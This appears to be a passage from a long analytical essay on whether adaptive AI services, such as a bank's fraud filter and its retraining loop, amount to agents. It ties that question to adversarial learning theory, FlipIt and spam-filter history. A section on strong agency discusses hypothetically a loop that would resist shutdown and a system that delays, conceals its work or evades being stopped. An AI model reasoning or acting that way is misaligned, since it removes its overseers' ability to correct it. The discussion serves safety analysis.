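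Drexler's treatment of competition has changed more. In the 2019 report, he argued that leaders could keep control of strategy without losing competitiveness. In the essays, he argues that great powers should avoid a contest for dominance. He writes in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (December 2024) that nobody can confidently predict the outcome of an armed conflict in which both sides use adaptive AI. He expects this uncertainty to last, and to push rivals towards cooperation as the risks grow. He made a similar argument in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (May 2025).

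He also suggests how defenders could become secure without better technology than attackers. If AI greatly expands what states can build, they could agree to deploy defensive systems on a far larger scale than offensive ones, and verify compliance. This plan requires a small number of identifiable opponents who can negotiate and inspect one another. A bank faces thousands of anonymous fraudsters and can't reach an agreement with them. Banks that cooperate could still benefit from scale, since together they can see more cases and run more tests than any one gang, but each new trick would work until they noticed it and released an update.

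## The case that the updating loop is already an agent

Drexler's model always includes something that notices a new trick and releases an update, which he treats as a set of services. But if the bank's filter and its builder count as a single system, that system watches fraudsters, tries out responses and keeps the ones that work. On the third view of adaptive opponents, this system is already an agent, so whether agents will displace services is the wrong question. Whether the view is right depends on what an agent is, and researchers have proposed several tests.

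### Systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

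Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it goes left. If the cheese is instead on the right with probability only 0.1, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, the two figures swap and the mouse starts going left. It would also start going left if the cheese probabilities stayed the same but the ice sent it the wrong way three times out of four.

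Further changes show what the mouse wants. If finding cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, it would stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affected its position, it would stop adjusting to the cheese as well, which shows that it had been making the choice for its effect. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into algorithms that identify decisions and goals, and prove the results correct under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

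Suppose someone alters a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning policy that developers have frozen after training generally won't adapt to new consequences, so it isn't an agent, but the training process is one because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

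### The filter and its loop

The bank's filter resembles the thermostat. Suppose that letting a £100 theft through costs the bank £100, and that stopping a genuine £100 payment costs it £5 because it annoys customers. Blocking is worthwhile when the chance of theft exceeds 5/105, or about 4.8%. The bank then introduces a text message that lets customers release a wrongly stopped payment in seconds, which cuts the cost of that mistake to 50p. The best threshold falls to about 0.5%, but the frozen filter still blocks at 4.8%. A loop that measures the cost of mistakes and refits the filter every week would soon lower the threshold. The loop is therefore an agent by the causal definition, although the filter is not.

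Whether the loop passes the test depends on what it measures. If an engineer set the £5 figure by hand, an automatic refit will keep using it, so the loop fails for this change. It passes for a new kind of theft, because confirmed cases reach the training data and alter the next version. It fails for phone scams, because the bank's old definition labels them as genuine payments. A loop that includes staff could adapt to all of these changes, but staff are already agents, so the claim is interesting only if the loop runs without people.

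Freezing a system's parameters doesn't always stop it from adapting, either. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns a system that is told about each change and responds without retraining, so it can be an agent even while frozen. The bank's filter has no input for this information, but a language model doing the same job might, because staff could add a paragraph about the latest scam to the text it reads with each payment.

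Drexler describes reinforcement learning differently. He separates the developers, the training system and the trained agent, and denies that the training system seeks reward. It supplies rewards and uses resources to run the agents that collect them. He allows that training algorithms can be seen as competing for the approval of developers, who keep some and discard others. He and Kenton and colleagues could agree on everything that happens in training and still disagree about whether to call the training process an agent. The causal definition is broad enough that natural selection could arguably count as an agent too.

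### Other tests on the same case

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have. People can also predict behaviour from the laws of physics, or by assuming that a thing will work as designed, as they do with alarm clocks. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in many cases really has beliefs. He applies the stance to people, chess computers and thermostats, which turn off the boiler when they "believe" that the room is warm enough.

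A fraudster who took this stance towards the frozen filter would expect it to grow suspicious by the hundredth £29 gift-card payment. It doesn't, which is why he makes money. The stance works much better for the loop. Without knowing anything about the bank's staff or software, he can predict that the loop will close any gap that costs the bank enough money, so he has limited time to exploit it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett's chapter, recommends debating how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, given the information available, instead of whether it is one.

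*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. It compares describing a system as a device, using a rule that maps inputs to outputs, with describing it as an agent, using a goal from which its behaviour is derived. Each kind of description starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then favours whichever predicts the behaviour better. In one version, each extra bit of length halves a description's weight, so if a goal and a rule predicted equally well but the goal was ten bits shorter, the odds would favour the goal by 1,024 to one.

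A falling stone is better described as a device, because saying that it "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since it is about equally simple to describe as a device or as an agent. AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose good Go moves without searching ahead, is much easier to describe as an agent, because the goal of winning at Go is far simpler to state than a long list of weights. A good fraud filter is similar, so this test can count a frozen filter as an agent where the causal definition does not. But as fraudsters find gaps, the filter's verdicts fit the goal of stopping theft less well, and the probability that it is an agent falls.

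Kenton and colleagues object that the calculation uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it may count accidental success, such as the rock's, as agency. There is also little evidence for it. Orseau and colleagues tested it on an object moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals, and it could distinguish goal-seeking paths from reactive ones. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they tested it only in such small worlds.

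Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, describes a broader category than agents, called optimising systems. An optimising system moves towards a small set of target states from many starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A team building a house is one, because the builders would replace a wall that someone removed overnight. A tree is also one, although it isn't a goal-directed agent. A network that identifies faces is an AI service but not an optimising system.

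Like the face recogniser, the frozen filter is not an optimising system by itself, but the filter and its loop together are. When a new trick lowers the share of fraud blocked, the next refit brings it back to 95%. Flint also asks which disturbances a system can survive and how easily someone could redirect it. The bank's loop recovers from new tricks but not from false entries among the confirmed cases, and anyone who controls those cases can point it at a different target. That makes the loop easy for managers to correct, but also easy for an intruder to misuse. We can infer little about danger from the category, though, since it also includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley.

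Ngo proposed a much more demanding standard in 2020, based on six features of goal-directedness that come in degrees: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. A scheduled refit has a little consequentialism, since it keeps whichever version loses least, and a little flexibility. It has no representation of itself and doesn't evaluate long plans or distant effects. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that Ngo meant agents in a much stronger sense than they do.

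### Agency and the choice of frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no measurement could settle such disagreements unless the observer first chooses a reference frame. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can check each of these conditions only relative to a frame. For example, one can describe even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C as having that goal, so the observer needs a further principle to say which goals are meaningful. A fixed rule looks adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the observer considers that the same input always produces the same output. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose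 a frame.

If they are right, Drexler and someone who sees an agent in the loop could agree on every fact about a bank and still disagree about where to draw the system's boundary. Drexler would draw it around the filter, and the other would also include the training software and perhaps the staff. But their choice doesn't change what the system does. If the loop would copy itself to another server to avoid a shutdown, it would do so wherever they drew the boundary. Testing for behaviour like this is more useful to a bank than deciding whether to call the loop an agent.

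### Weak and strong agency

The causal definition captures agency only in the weak sense. Most of the feared consequences come from agency in the strong sense, which adds long plans, broad aims and self-protection. Drexler's report takes its list of these consequences from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to preserve itself and its goals, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Drexler replies that these pursuits are useful only for goals that extend into the future, and would be a waste of effort for a system that only has to translate a sentence.

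Whether the loop has a reason to resist being switched off depends on the time horizon of its objective. If the objective each week is to minimise losses on the cases confirmed so far, it has no reason to resist, because a shutdown next week doesn't affect this week's result. Now suppose the objective is to minimise total losses over a year, and the bank considers switching the loop off after week ten without replacing it. After nineteen more weeks the filter would block nothing. On the bank's figures, losses over the remaining forty-two weeks would be about £33 million, compared with about £3 million if the refits continued. A system that could foresee and prevent the shutdown would therefore reduce losses by about £30 million by doing so. It would need a long horizon, knowledge of the planned shutdown and some means of preventing it, and a scheduled refit has none of these.

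An observer could look for four marks of the strong sense.

| Mark | Scheduled refit | Strong agent running the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Changes the filter's parameters | Can also contact customers, move money or obtain more computing power |
| Planning horizon | Fits the cases confirmed so far | Accepts losses now for gains months later |
| Freedom to change its objective | Uses the bank's definition of fraud and measure of loss | Can rewrite both |
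| Behaviour when someone tries to stop it | Stays off until someone restarts it | Delays, conceals its work or finds a way around |

The bank can check the system's range of actions and its freedom to change objectives by looking at its permissions, before anything goes wrong. Horizon and resistance are harder to check, since a system that plans well could behave differently in a test. Range matters a great deal even in a system without sophisticated reasoning. Drexler gives the example of a system driven by reinforcement learning, with internet access and the objective of maximising the money flowing into certain accounts, which might make a financial bet pay off by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

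An agent in the weak sense still poses one serious risk, which Kenton and colleagues illustrate with recommender systems that can raise clicks by nudging people towards extreme views, which are more predictable. Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and other researchers had earlier proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user. But developers often fit such a model to past clicks, so the way people change in response to recommendations affects the model and, through it, the system's behaviour. The system may therefore still influence people in a goal-directed way. Similarly, if the bank's loop kept whichever filter led to the fewest reported losses, it might favour one whose warnings left victims too embarrassed to complain, which would harm customers even though the loop had no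 plan and no interest in its own survival.

### Drexler's reply and his concessions

Drexler's 2019 report also addresses the idea that a system made of capable agents must itself act as a single agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions maximises the expected value of some function, called its utility. Drexler points out that a system that does nothing, or acts only once, meets these conditions trivially. A service can therefore be perfectly rational and highly intelligent without having broad aims.

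Drexler adds that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents, so a group of them need not maximise any utility function. Suppose three services review candidate filters A, B and C. One looks for missed fraud and ranks them A, B, C. Another looks for wrongly blocked customers and ranks them B, C, A. The third estimates running costs and ranks them C, A, B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No utility function can produce that cycle, so the panel doesn't maximise one, although each member does. Drexler also notes that a client can choose between rival services, which isn't possible with a single agent.

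This shows that a system of services can avoid acting as one agent, but not that it will. The panel avoids it because its members want different things, and a bank that judged everything by weekly reported losses would remove that protection. Kenton and colleagues describe a system whose parts do form one agent. In actor-critic training, the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately and the actor only follows the critic's advice, but together they pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues warn that someone who modelled only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence its surroundings.

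Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, or between agents and non-agents generally. He warns that coupled services could develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, so he recommends that designers also study agents. But he cautions against attributing a will to every large system with persistent tendencies. The global economy acquires resources and improves its technology through many local incentives, and he expects systems of AI services to show similar tendencies, which he calls tropisms. The bank's loop could develop such a tropism without being an agent in the strong sense. If switching it off would cost £30 million, managers will keep it running even if it does nothing to protect itself.

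### Where the three positions part

Much of the disagreement over the loop is therefore about words, but four questions have answers that don't depend on them.

1. Does updating hold losses level? Drexler's model needs the bank to keep restoring its filter at an affordable cost. The case for agents predicts that bounded updates will recover less each time, or that their cost will keep rising. Those who call the loop an agent can accept either result, but if losses stay level they will credit the loop and not the filter.
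2. Who is faster? If fraudsters change tactics more often than the bank can release updates, the bank has to adapt between releases or take people out of the process. If the bank is faster, or can prepare for attacks before they arrive, a fixed filter with a good loop may be enough.
3. Does adapting need an agent in the strong sense, or create one? Ngo's objections suggest that it may need one, because only a broad and fast learner can cope with opponents who try anything. Drexler thinks that bounded services can do the work. Those who see an agent in the loop have shown that it is one in the weak sense, and their position is alarming only if competition gradually gives such loops longer horizons and wider powers.
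4. Can human approval bound the loop at a tolerable cost? Drexler relies on people to set limits and watch results, and Gwern expects competition to push them out. The answer matters most if the loop is an agent, since approval is then the main thing that stops it from changing its own objective.

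## What theory says about learning against an opponent who reacts

Researchers have studied two of the four questions mathematically: whether updating keeps losses steady, and how much speed matters. They have modeled these questions as games between a filter and an evader, as repeated retraining, and as contests over timing. Each answer depends on an assumption about how the opponent reacts.

### One filter and one evader

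*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) presents an early model in which both sides have costs. It studies a "naive Bayes" spam filter, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in honest mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer can lower the total by adding innocent words. In the experiments he lost one unit for each added word and gained twenty for each message that got through, so he would add up to about twenty words and leave a message unchanged if that wasn't enough.

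Their improved filter assumes that the spammer reasons this way. When a message looks innocent, the filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have disguised as that message, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. The test data were 2,412 honest messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer reacted and all 481 afterwards. The improved filter missed 93 and blocked no honest mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the improved filter missed 164 spam messages and the ordinary filter missed 408.

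These results assume that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer doesn't know the filter has been adjusted to counter his evasion. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns for many rounds. The two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. When spammers added certain innocent words to their messages, the retrained filter stopped counting those words as signs of legitimate mail. The spammers then dropped the words, and the next retrained filter counted them as innocent again. The defender's losses rose and fell without growing over time, which is a crude form of parity.

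*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies how well a classifier can do if everyone knows its rules. The model has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f. Contestant, whose true features are x, may change them to y at a cost c(x, y) before Jury judges him. Acceptance is worth 2 more to him than rejection, so he will change his features to gain acceptance if the cost is below 2. Jury wants her verdict to match h(x), the correct verdict on his original features. The strategic maximum is the highest share of correct verdicts that any published classifier can achieve when Contestant responds as well as he can.

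Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants whose true credit score is above 600, and applicants can afford to raise their scores by up to 100 points. If the lender publishes a threshold of 600, everyone with a true score above 500 can reach it. If it publishes 700, only those with a true score above 600 can, so every decision is correct even though many of the accepted applicants have inflated their scores.

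The main theorem covers "separable" costs, which have the form c(x, y) = max{0, c<sub>2</sub>(y) − c<sub>1</sub>(x)}, where c<sub>2</sub> depends only on the new features and c<sub>1</sub> only on the old ones. For these, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that learns from labelled examples and gets as close as desired to the strategic maximum, however complicated the correct rule h is. For general costs, even ones that behave like distances, coming close is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can always do it unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no polynomial-time method can always find even a local optimum unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. These hardness results describe worst cases. On real review spam from a Brazilian social network, the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues beat a standard classifier after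 only a little gaming, even when the cost function it used was partly wrong.

Jury's classifier never needs an update as long as the costs of adapting to it stay the same, but in fraud they change. The invented bank's filter failed when thieves could buy customers' payment histories and use them to imitate those customers convincingly and cheaply. Raising the threshold also works best when honest people adapt too, and few honest customers change how they pay to get past a fraud filter.

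### When retraining settles down

Most defenders retrain on recent data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out in *Performative Prediction* when repeated retraining converges. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. Each retraining chooses the θ<sub>t+1</sub> that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θ<sub>t</sub>). A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it causes gives back the same model.

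The condition for reaching such a model uses three numbers.

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how strongly the population reacts. If the parameters move by one unit, the data move by at most ε.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss has one sharp minimum.

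If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If ε ≥ γ/β, retraining can fail to converge.

Suppose the bank's filter has one parameter, θ, which is its estimate of the typical theft in pounds. Its loss is the squared error of that estimate. For this loss β = γ, so the condition is ε < 1. Fraudsters respond to a higher estimate with smaller thefts, so the typical theft becomes 300 − εθ. The bank starts at θ = 100 and retrains only on the latest data.

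| Strength of reaction | Successive estimates (£) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 100, 250, 175, 212.5, … | Settles at 200 |
| ε = 1 | 100, 200, 100, 200, … | Alternates for ever |
| ε = 1.5 | 100, 150, 75, 187.5, 18.75, … | Swings widen |

Perdomo and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation using the records of 18,357 loan applicants, who could manipulate three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly and never settled when they reacted strongly.

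A stable model is the best response to the data it causes, but a different model might cause better data and perform better overall. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model is close to the best overall model when reactions are weak. A bank whose losses have levelled off after many refits could still be stuck with a worse filter than one designed with the fraudsters' reaction in mind.

The theorem also requires D to stay fixed, so that releasing the same model at two different times produces the same data. Fraudsters who buy a new tool between the two releases break this assumption. The theorem therefore covers only opponents who adjust within a fixed set of tactics.

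### Three meanings of regret

Learning theorists usually measure a defender's performance by regret, its total loss minus that of some benchmark. Suppose that in each of T rounds the defender chooses a setting x<sub>t</sub>, and f<sub>t</sub>(x) is the loss that setting x would cause in round t. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average gap per round shrinks towards zero, but how much this helps the defender depends on the benchmark.

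**Static regret** compares the defender with the best single setting in hindsight: Σf<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>) − min<sub>x</sub> Σf<sub>t</sub>(x). A defender with low static regret has done about as well as the best fixed filter would have on the fraud that arrived.

Retraining settles if its static regret is low, even when people react strongly. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved this for any learning method whose static regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the defender picks at random among the models the method has produced, the mixture is stable to within the average regret per round. The proof assumes nothing about how people react. Earlier theorems needed weak reactions, as *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) also notes. Farina and Perdomo allow mixtures because a single stable model sometimes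 doesn't exist, and finding one can be computationally intractable.

Their result covers retraining on all past data, for losses such as squared error. In the example with ε = 1.5, a bank that averaged every theft so far would estimate 100, 150, 112.5, 118.75 and 119.5, approaching 120. The estimates of the bank that used only the latest data swung more and more widely. So the bank can avoid a runaway cycle without a faster or more sophisticated system. But old data make its estimates worse when the fraudsters have permanently changed their behavior.

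**Dynamic regret** uses a harder benchmark, the best setting for each round: Σf<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>) − Σmin<sub>x</sub> f<sub>t</sub>(x). In an example adapted from *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013), the loss is x² in the first half of the rounds and (x − 1)² in the second half. The best single setting is ½, which loses ¼ every round. A defender who switched from 0 to 1 at the halfway point would lose nothing. Using ½ throughout therefore gives zero static regret but a dynamic regret of T/4.

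Besbes and colleagues limit the opponent by a variation budget V<sub>T</sub>. They measure the change in each round as the largest change in any setting's loss since the previous round, and these changes can add up to at most V<sub>T</sub>. When losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and the defender gets a noisy signal of which direction would improve its setting, the lowest regret any method can guarantee is on the order of V<sub>T</sub><sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup>.

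A simple method achieves this rate by running an ordinary learner and restarting it every Δ rounds. The learner's static regret is about √Δ per batch, so over T/Δ batches it adds up to about T/√Δ. The task can also change within a batch while the benchmark stays fixed, which adds at most 2ΔV<sub>T</sub> in total. Shorter batches keep the data fresher but give the learner less of it, and the two sources of regret balance when Δ is about (T/V<sub>T</sub>)<sup>2/3</sup>.

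The average change per round is v = V<sub>T</sub>/T. Ignoring constant factors, the best restart interval is v<sup>−2/3</sup> rounds and the average excess loss is v<sup>1/3</sup>. With v = 0.001, the defender should restart every 100 rounds and will lose about 0.1 more per round than the ideal. With eight times as much change, it should restart every 25 rounds, and the excess doubles to 0.2. The earlier table of refit schedules left out the shortage of fresh data, so it made faster refits look better than they are. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) shows that a defender can match the V<sub>T</sub><sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup> rate without knowing the variation budget in advance.

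Besbes and colleagues also prove that if the total change grows in proportion to time, no method can make the average gap vanish. Opponents who never stop adapting put the defender in this position. The gap can still hold steady, at a size that depends on how fast they change the task, and this is the closest result in this theory to a proof of parity. But a steady gap doesn't guarantee steady results, because the benchmark can also get worse. Against thieves with stolen payment histories, even the best setting fails, so a bank that matched it exactly could still lose heavily.

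**Policy regret** accounts for the opponent's reactions. Static and dynamic regret both take the fraud that arrived as given, although the bank's own filters helped to provoke it. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out that when the opponent reacts, static regret compares the defender with an impossible situation in which the opponent responds to one series of actions while the defender plays another. A learner can even keep its regret low by choosing an action that provokes the opponent into making every option equally bad.

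Arora and colleagues therefore let the loss f<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>) depend on everything the defender has done so far. Policy regret is the defender's total loss minus what it would have lost by playing the best single action y in every round, with the opponent reacting to y. A defender with low policy regret has done about as well as if it had released the best fixed filter on the first day and the fraudsters had adapted to it.

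No defender can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against an opponent with unlimited memory. Any defender plays some action y in the first round with a probability p above zero. The opponent can cause no loss in that round, then cause the maximum loss of 1 in every later round if the first action was y, and no loss otherwise. The defender's expected loss is about pT, while playing a different action throughout would have led to no loss, so policy regret grows in proportion to T. Static regret is zero, because after the first round all actions do equally well.

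Such a grudge is extreme, but some mistakes in fraud prevention have lasting effects. If a bank's first filter lets criminals collect thousands of customers' details, later filters have to stop better-equipped criminals.

The defender can do better if the opponent's reaction depends only on the defender's current action and the previous m. The defender can then hold each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and learn only from the batch's average loss. Actions from earlier batches affect at most the first m rounds of each batch. If fraudsters need three days to adjust to a new filter and the bank keeps each version for thirty, old versions affect only 10% of the days it measures. For a defender choosing among a fixed number of options, Arora and colleagues obtain policy regret of order T<sup>2/3</sup>, so the average gap per round approaches zero as T grows.

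This is a reason not to update as fast as possible. A bank that replaced its filter every day would never see how fraudsters respond to any one version. It could still close known gaps daily, but it would learn little about whether a filter deters fraud or only shifts it elsewhere.

Recent work keeps the same assumption. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies settings with hidden information, where the opponent reacts to a limited number of the learner's recent policies by a fixed rule. In *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), the opponent adapts after a delay, and the resulting losses for a defender with a fixed threshold grow in proportion to time.

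### Who responds to whom

The models of Dalvi and Hardt fix the order of moves in advance. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the order depends on how quickly each side adapts compared with the other. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers study it and write messages that get past it, so the filter leads and the spammers follow. If the filter retrains every few hours and the spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers lead, and they have to choose messages that will still work after the filter has responded.

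Zrnic and colleagues prove that when one side adapts much faster, the contest settles at the outcome of a game in which the slower side moves first. In a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, moving second is never worse than moving first. Suppose that fraudsters can attack by phone or online and that the bank can guard only one channel at a time. If the bank moves first, the fraudsters choose the other channel and every attack succeeds, but if the fraudsters move first, the bank guards the channel they chose and every attack fails.

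In less hostile contests, both sides can prefer a faster defender. In one of the paper's examples, people inflate their features, up to a budget B, to get a higher prediction from a regression model. With B = 2, no noise and the true effect scaled to 1, the model's loss falls from 0.4 when the model leads to 0.25 when the people lead, and the people's gain rises from 0.4 to 0.5. People inflate their features less when they lead because they know the model will discount a feature that everyone inflates. Fraudsters and banks share few interests of this kind, so the result is more relevant to loan applicants than to fraud.

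A fast follower is also predictable. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and came back to higher fares. The drivers made money because the algorithm reacted much faster than they did.

### Tempo in FlipIt

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) presents a game in which the value of speed can be calculated exactly. The game models attacks in which an intruder takes over a computer system without the owner noticing. A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can move at any time, and whoever moved last controls the resource. Players find out who is in control only when they move, and each move has a cost.

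Suppose the defender and the attacker each move at regular intervals, with random starting points. The defender makes α<sub>0</sub> moves per unit of time and the attacker α<sub>1</sub>, so the gaps between their moves are 1/α<sub>0</sub> and 1/α<sub>1</sub>. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the calculation has three steps.

1. Take the interval between two of the defender's moves. The attacker moves at most once in it, and does so with probability α<sub>1</sub>/α<sub>0</sub>, the ratio of the rates.
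2. If he moves, the moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval. On average he controls the resource for the remaining half, until the defender's next move.
3. His share of the time is therefore α<sub>1</sub>/(2α<sub>0</sub>), half the ratio of the rates.

If the attacker is faster, the same reasoning gives the defender control for a fraction α<sub>0</sub>/(2α<sub>1</sub>) of the time. A defender who moves four times as often as the attacker leaves the attacker in control for ¼ ÷ 2 = 12.5% of the time. If the attacker is the one moving four times as often, that figure rises to 87.5%.

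| Defender's speed relative to attacker's | Attacker's share of the time |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 87.5% |
| One half | 75% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice | 25% |
| Four times | 12.5% |
| Eight times | 6.25% |

Extra speed matters most when the two sides are nearly equally fast. A defender who speeds up from half the attacker's speed to the same speed gains 25 percentage points, and doubling speed again gains another 25. The next doubling gains 12.5 points, and no finite speed reduces the attacker's share to zero.

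How often each side should move depends on the cost of a move. Let k<sub>0</sub> and k<sub>1</sub> be the costs of a move for the defender and the attacker, measured in units of time in control. Each side tries to maximize its share of time in control minus the cost of its moves. If the defender's moves cost less, the only equilibrium has the defender moving at rate 1/(2k<sub>1</sub>) and the attacker at rate k<sub>0</sub>/(2k<sub>1</sub>²), so the defender moves k<sub>1</sub>/k<sub>0</sub> times as often. For example, a defender whose moves cost a quarter as much as the attacker's moves four times as often. The attacker is then in control 12.5% of the time, which just equals the cost of its moves. If the defender moves any faster than 1/(2k<sub>1</sub>), an attacker without feedback does best not to move at all.

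If a defender moves on a regular schedule, an attacker who learns when the last move happened can work out the schedule, strike just after each move and keep control most of the time. A bank that releases a new version of its filter every Monday morning gives fraudsters a similar opportunity. The defender can prevent this by moving at random intervals drawn from an exponential distribution, because the time since the last move then does not help predict the next one. Against this defense, the attacker's best response is to move at regular intervals and ignore what he has learned.

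FlipIt overstates how well a fraud filter can do, because each of the defender's moves restores full control, even if the defender doesn't know whether an attack has happened. Changing a password works like that, but refitting a filter closes only the gaps that the bank has found. If a bank updates its filter four times as often as fraudsters find new tricks, gaps could still be open for more than the 12.5% of the time that FlipIt predicts for periodic moves, because complaints arrive late.

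### Where the theory needs an agent

None of these results requires an agent inside the service. The classifier of Hardt and colleagues does not change after release. The results on retraining and regret require a loop that follows a rule developers can write in advance, such as averaging all past data, starting afresh on a schedule, or keeping each version for a month. Speed decides the outcome only in the work of Zrnic and colleagues and in FlipIt, where a loop that releases new versions quickly enough is enough.

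The impossibility theorem does not support using agents either, because it applies to every possible defender. A wrong first move would set back a highly capable agent as much as a simple program.

The theorems apply whether the learning happens inside the service or outside it. A round could be a month between releases or a single payment, so a filter that updated itself after each payment would have the same guarantees as one updated by an outside loop. Even if the learning had to happen inside the service for speed, as it might against a scammer on the phone, the service would still be choosing among fixed options by a fixed rule.

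In FlipIt, van Dijk and colleagues conjecture that against an attacker who sees the defender's last move, a defender who also uses feedback to time its moves can do strictly better than one who does not. They leave the case in which both sides adapt as an open problem.

The stronger argument for agents concerns changes that these models leave out. They all fix the defender's possible actions or parameters at the start, so they cover refitting a system but not redesigning it or changing its specification. The theorems therefore neither support nor refute Ngo's claim that only a broad, fast learner can cope with such changes. Dalvi and colleagues expected people to make them. They wrote that filters facing adversaries will always need regular human intervention, and suggested extending their game so that people could add new features in each round.

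## Spam filtering and payment fraud detection

The long fights against spam and stolen payment cards show how often people have had to redesign or respecify the defences, and whether losses stayed level.

### Spam since the first filters

The earliest spam filters were lists of handwritten rules. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules before he published *A Plan for Spam* (2002). Searching for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch. Stricter rules also blocked more legitimate mail, which he considered about ten times worse for most users than receiving spam. Each new rule was a refit by hand. Blocklists, which record the addresses of computers that have sent spam, were a redesign because they used the sender as a new input. Spammers responded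 by sending from new addresses and through hijacked computers, so the lists needed constant refitting too.

Graham then redesigned his filter around word statistics, though he told the interviewer Haskins that he had invented only a variant of an existing idea. The program counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It used these counts to estimate the probability p that a message containing the word was spam, counting each appearance in legitimate mail twice to avoid blocking such mail. For a new message, it took the fifteen words whose probabilities were farthest from 0.5 and combined them as Πp / (Πp + Π(1 − p)). Two words with p of 0.97 and 0.99, for example, give 99.97%. The filter treated anything above 90% as spam. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail, but Graham tested it only on his own mail.

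This redesign made later refits automatic. When spammers replaced letters with digits to get past rules that looked for a word, the disguised spelling became stronger evidence of spam than the normal one, because honest people hardly ever used it. The filter also learned what counted as spam from the user, who pressed one button to delete a message and another to delete it as spam, so the next refit would reflect any change in the user's idea of spam. A bank's fraud filter can't let users define fraud in this way, because the bank and the law decide what counts. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* reports that a filter of this kind, learning from one user, was 95% accurate within a day, 97% within a week and nearly 99% after two months.

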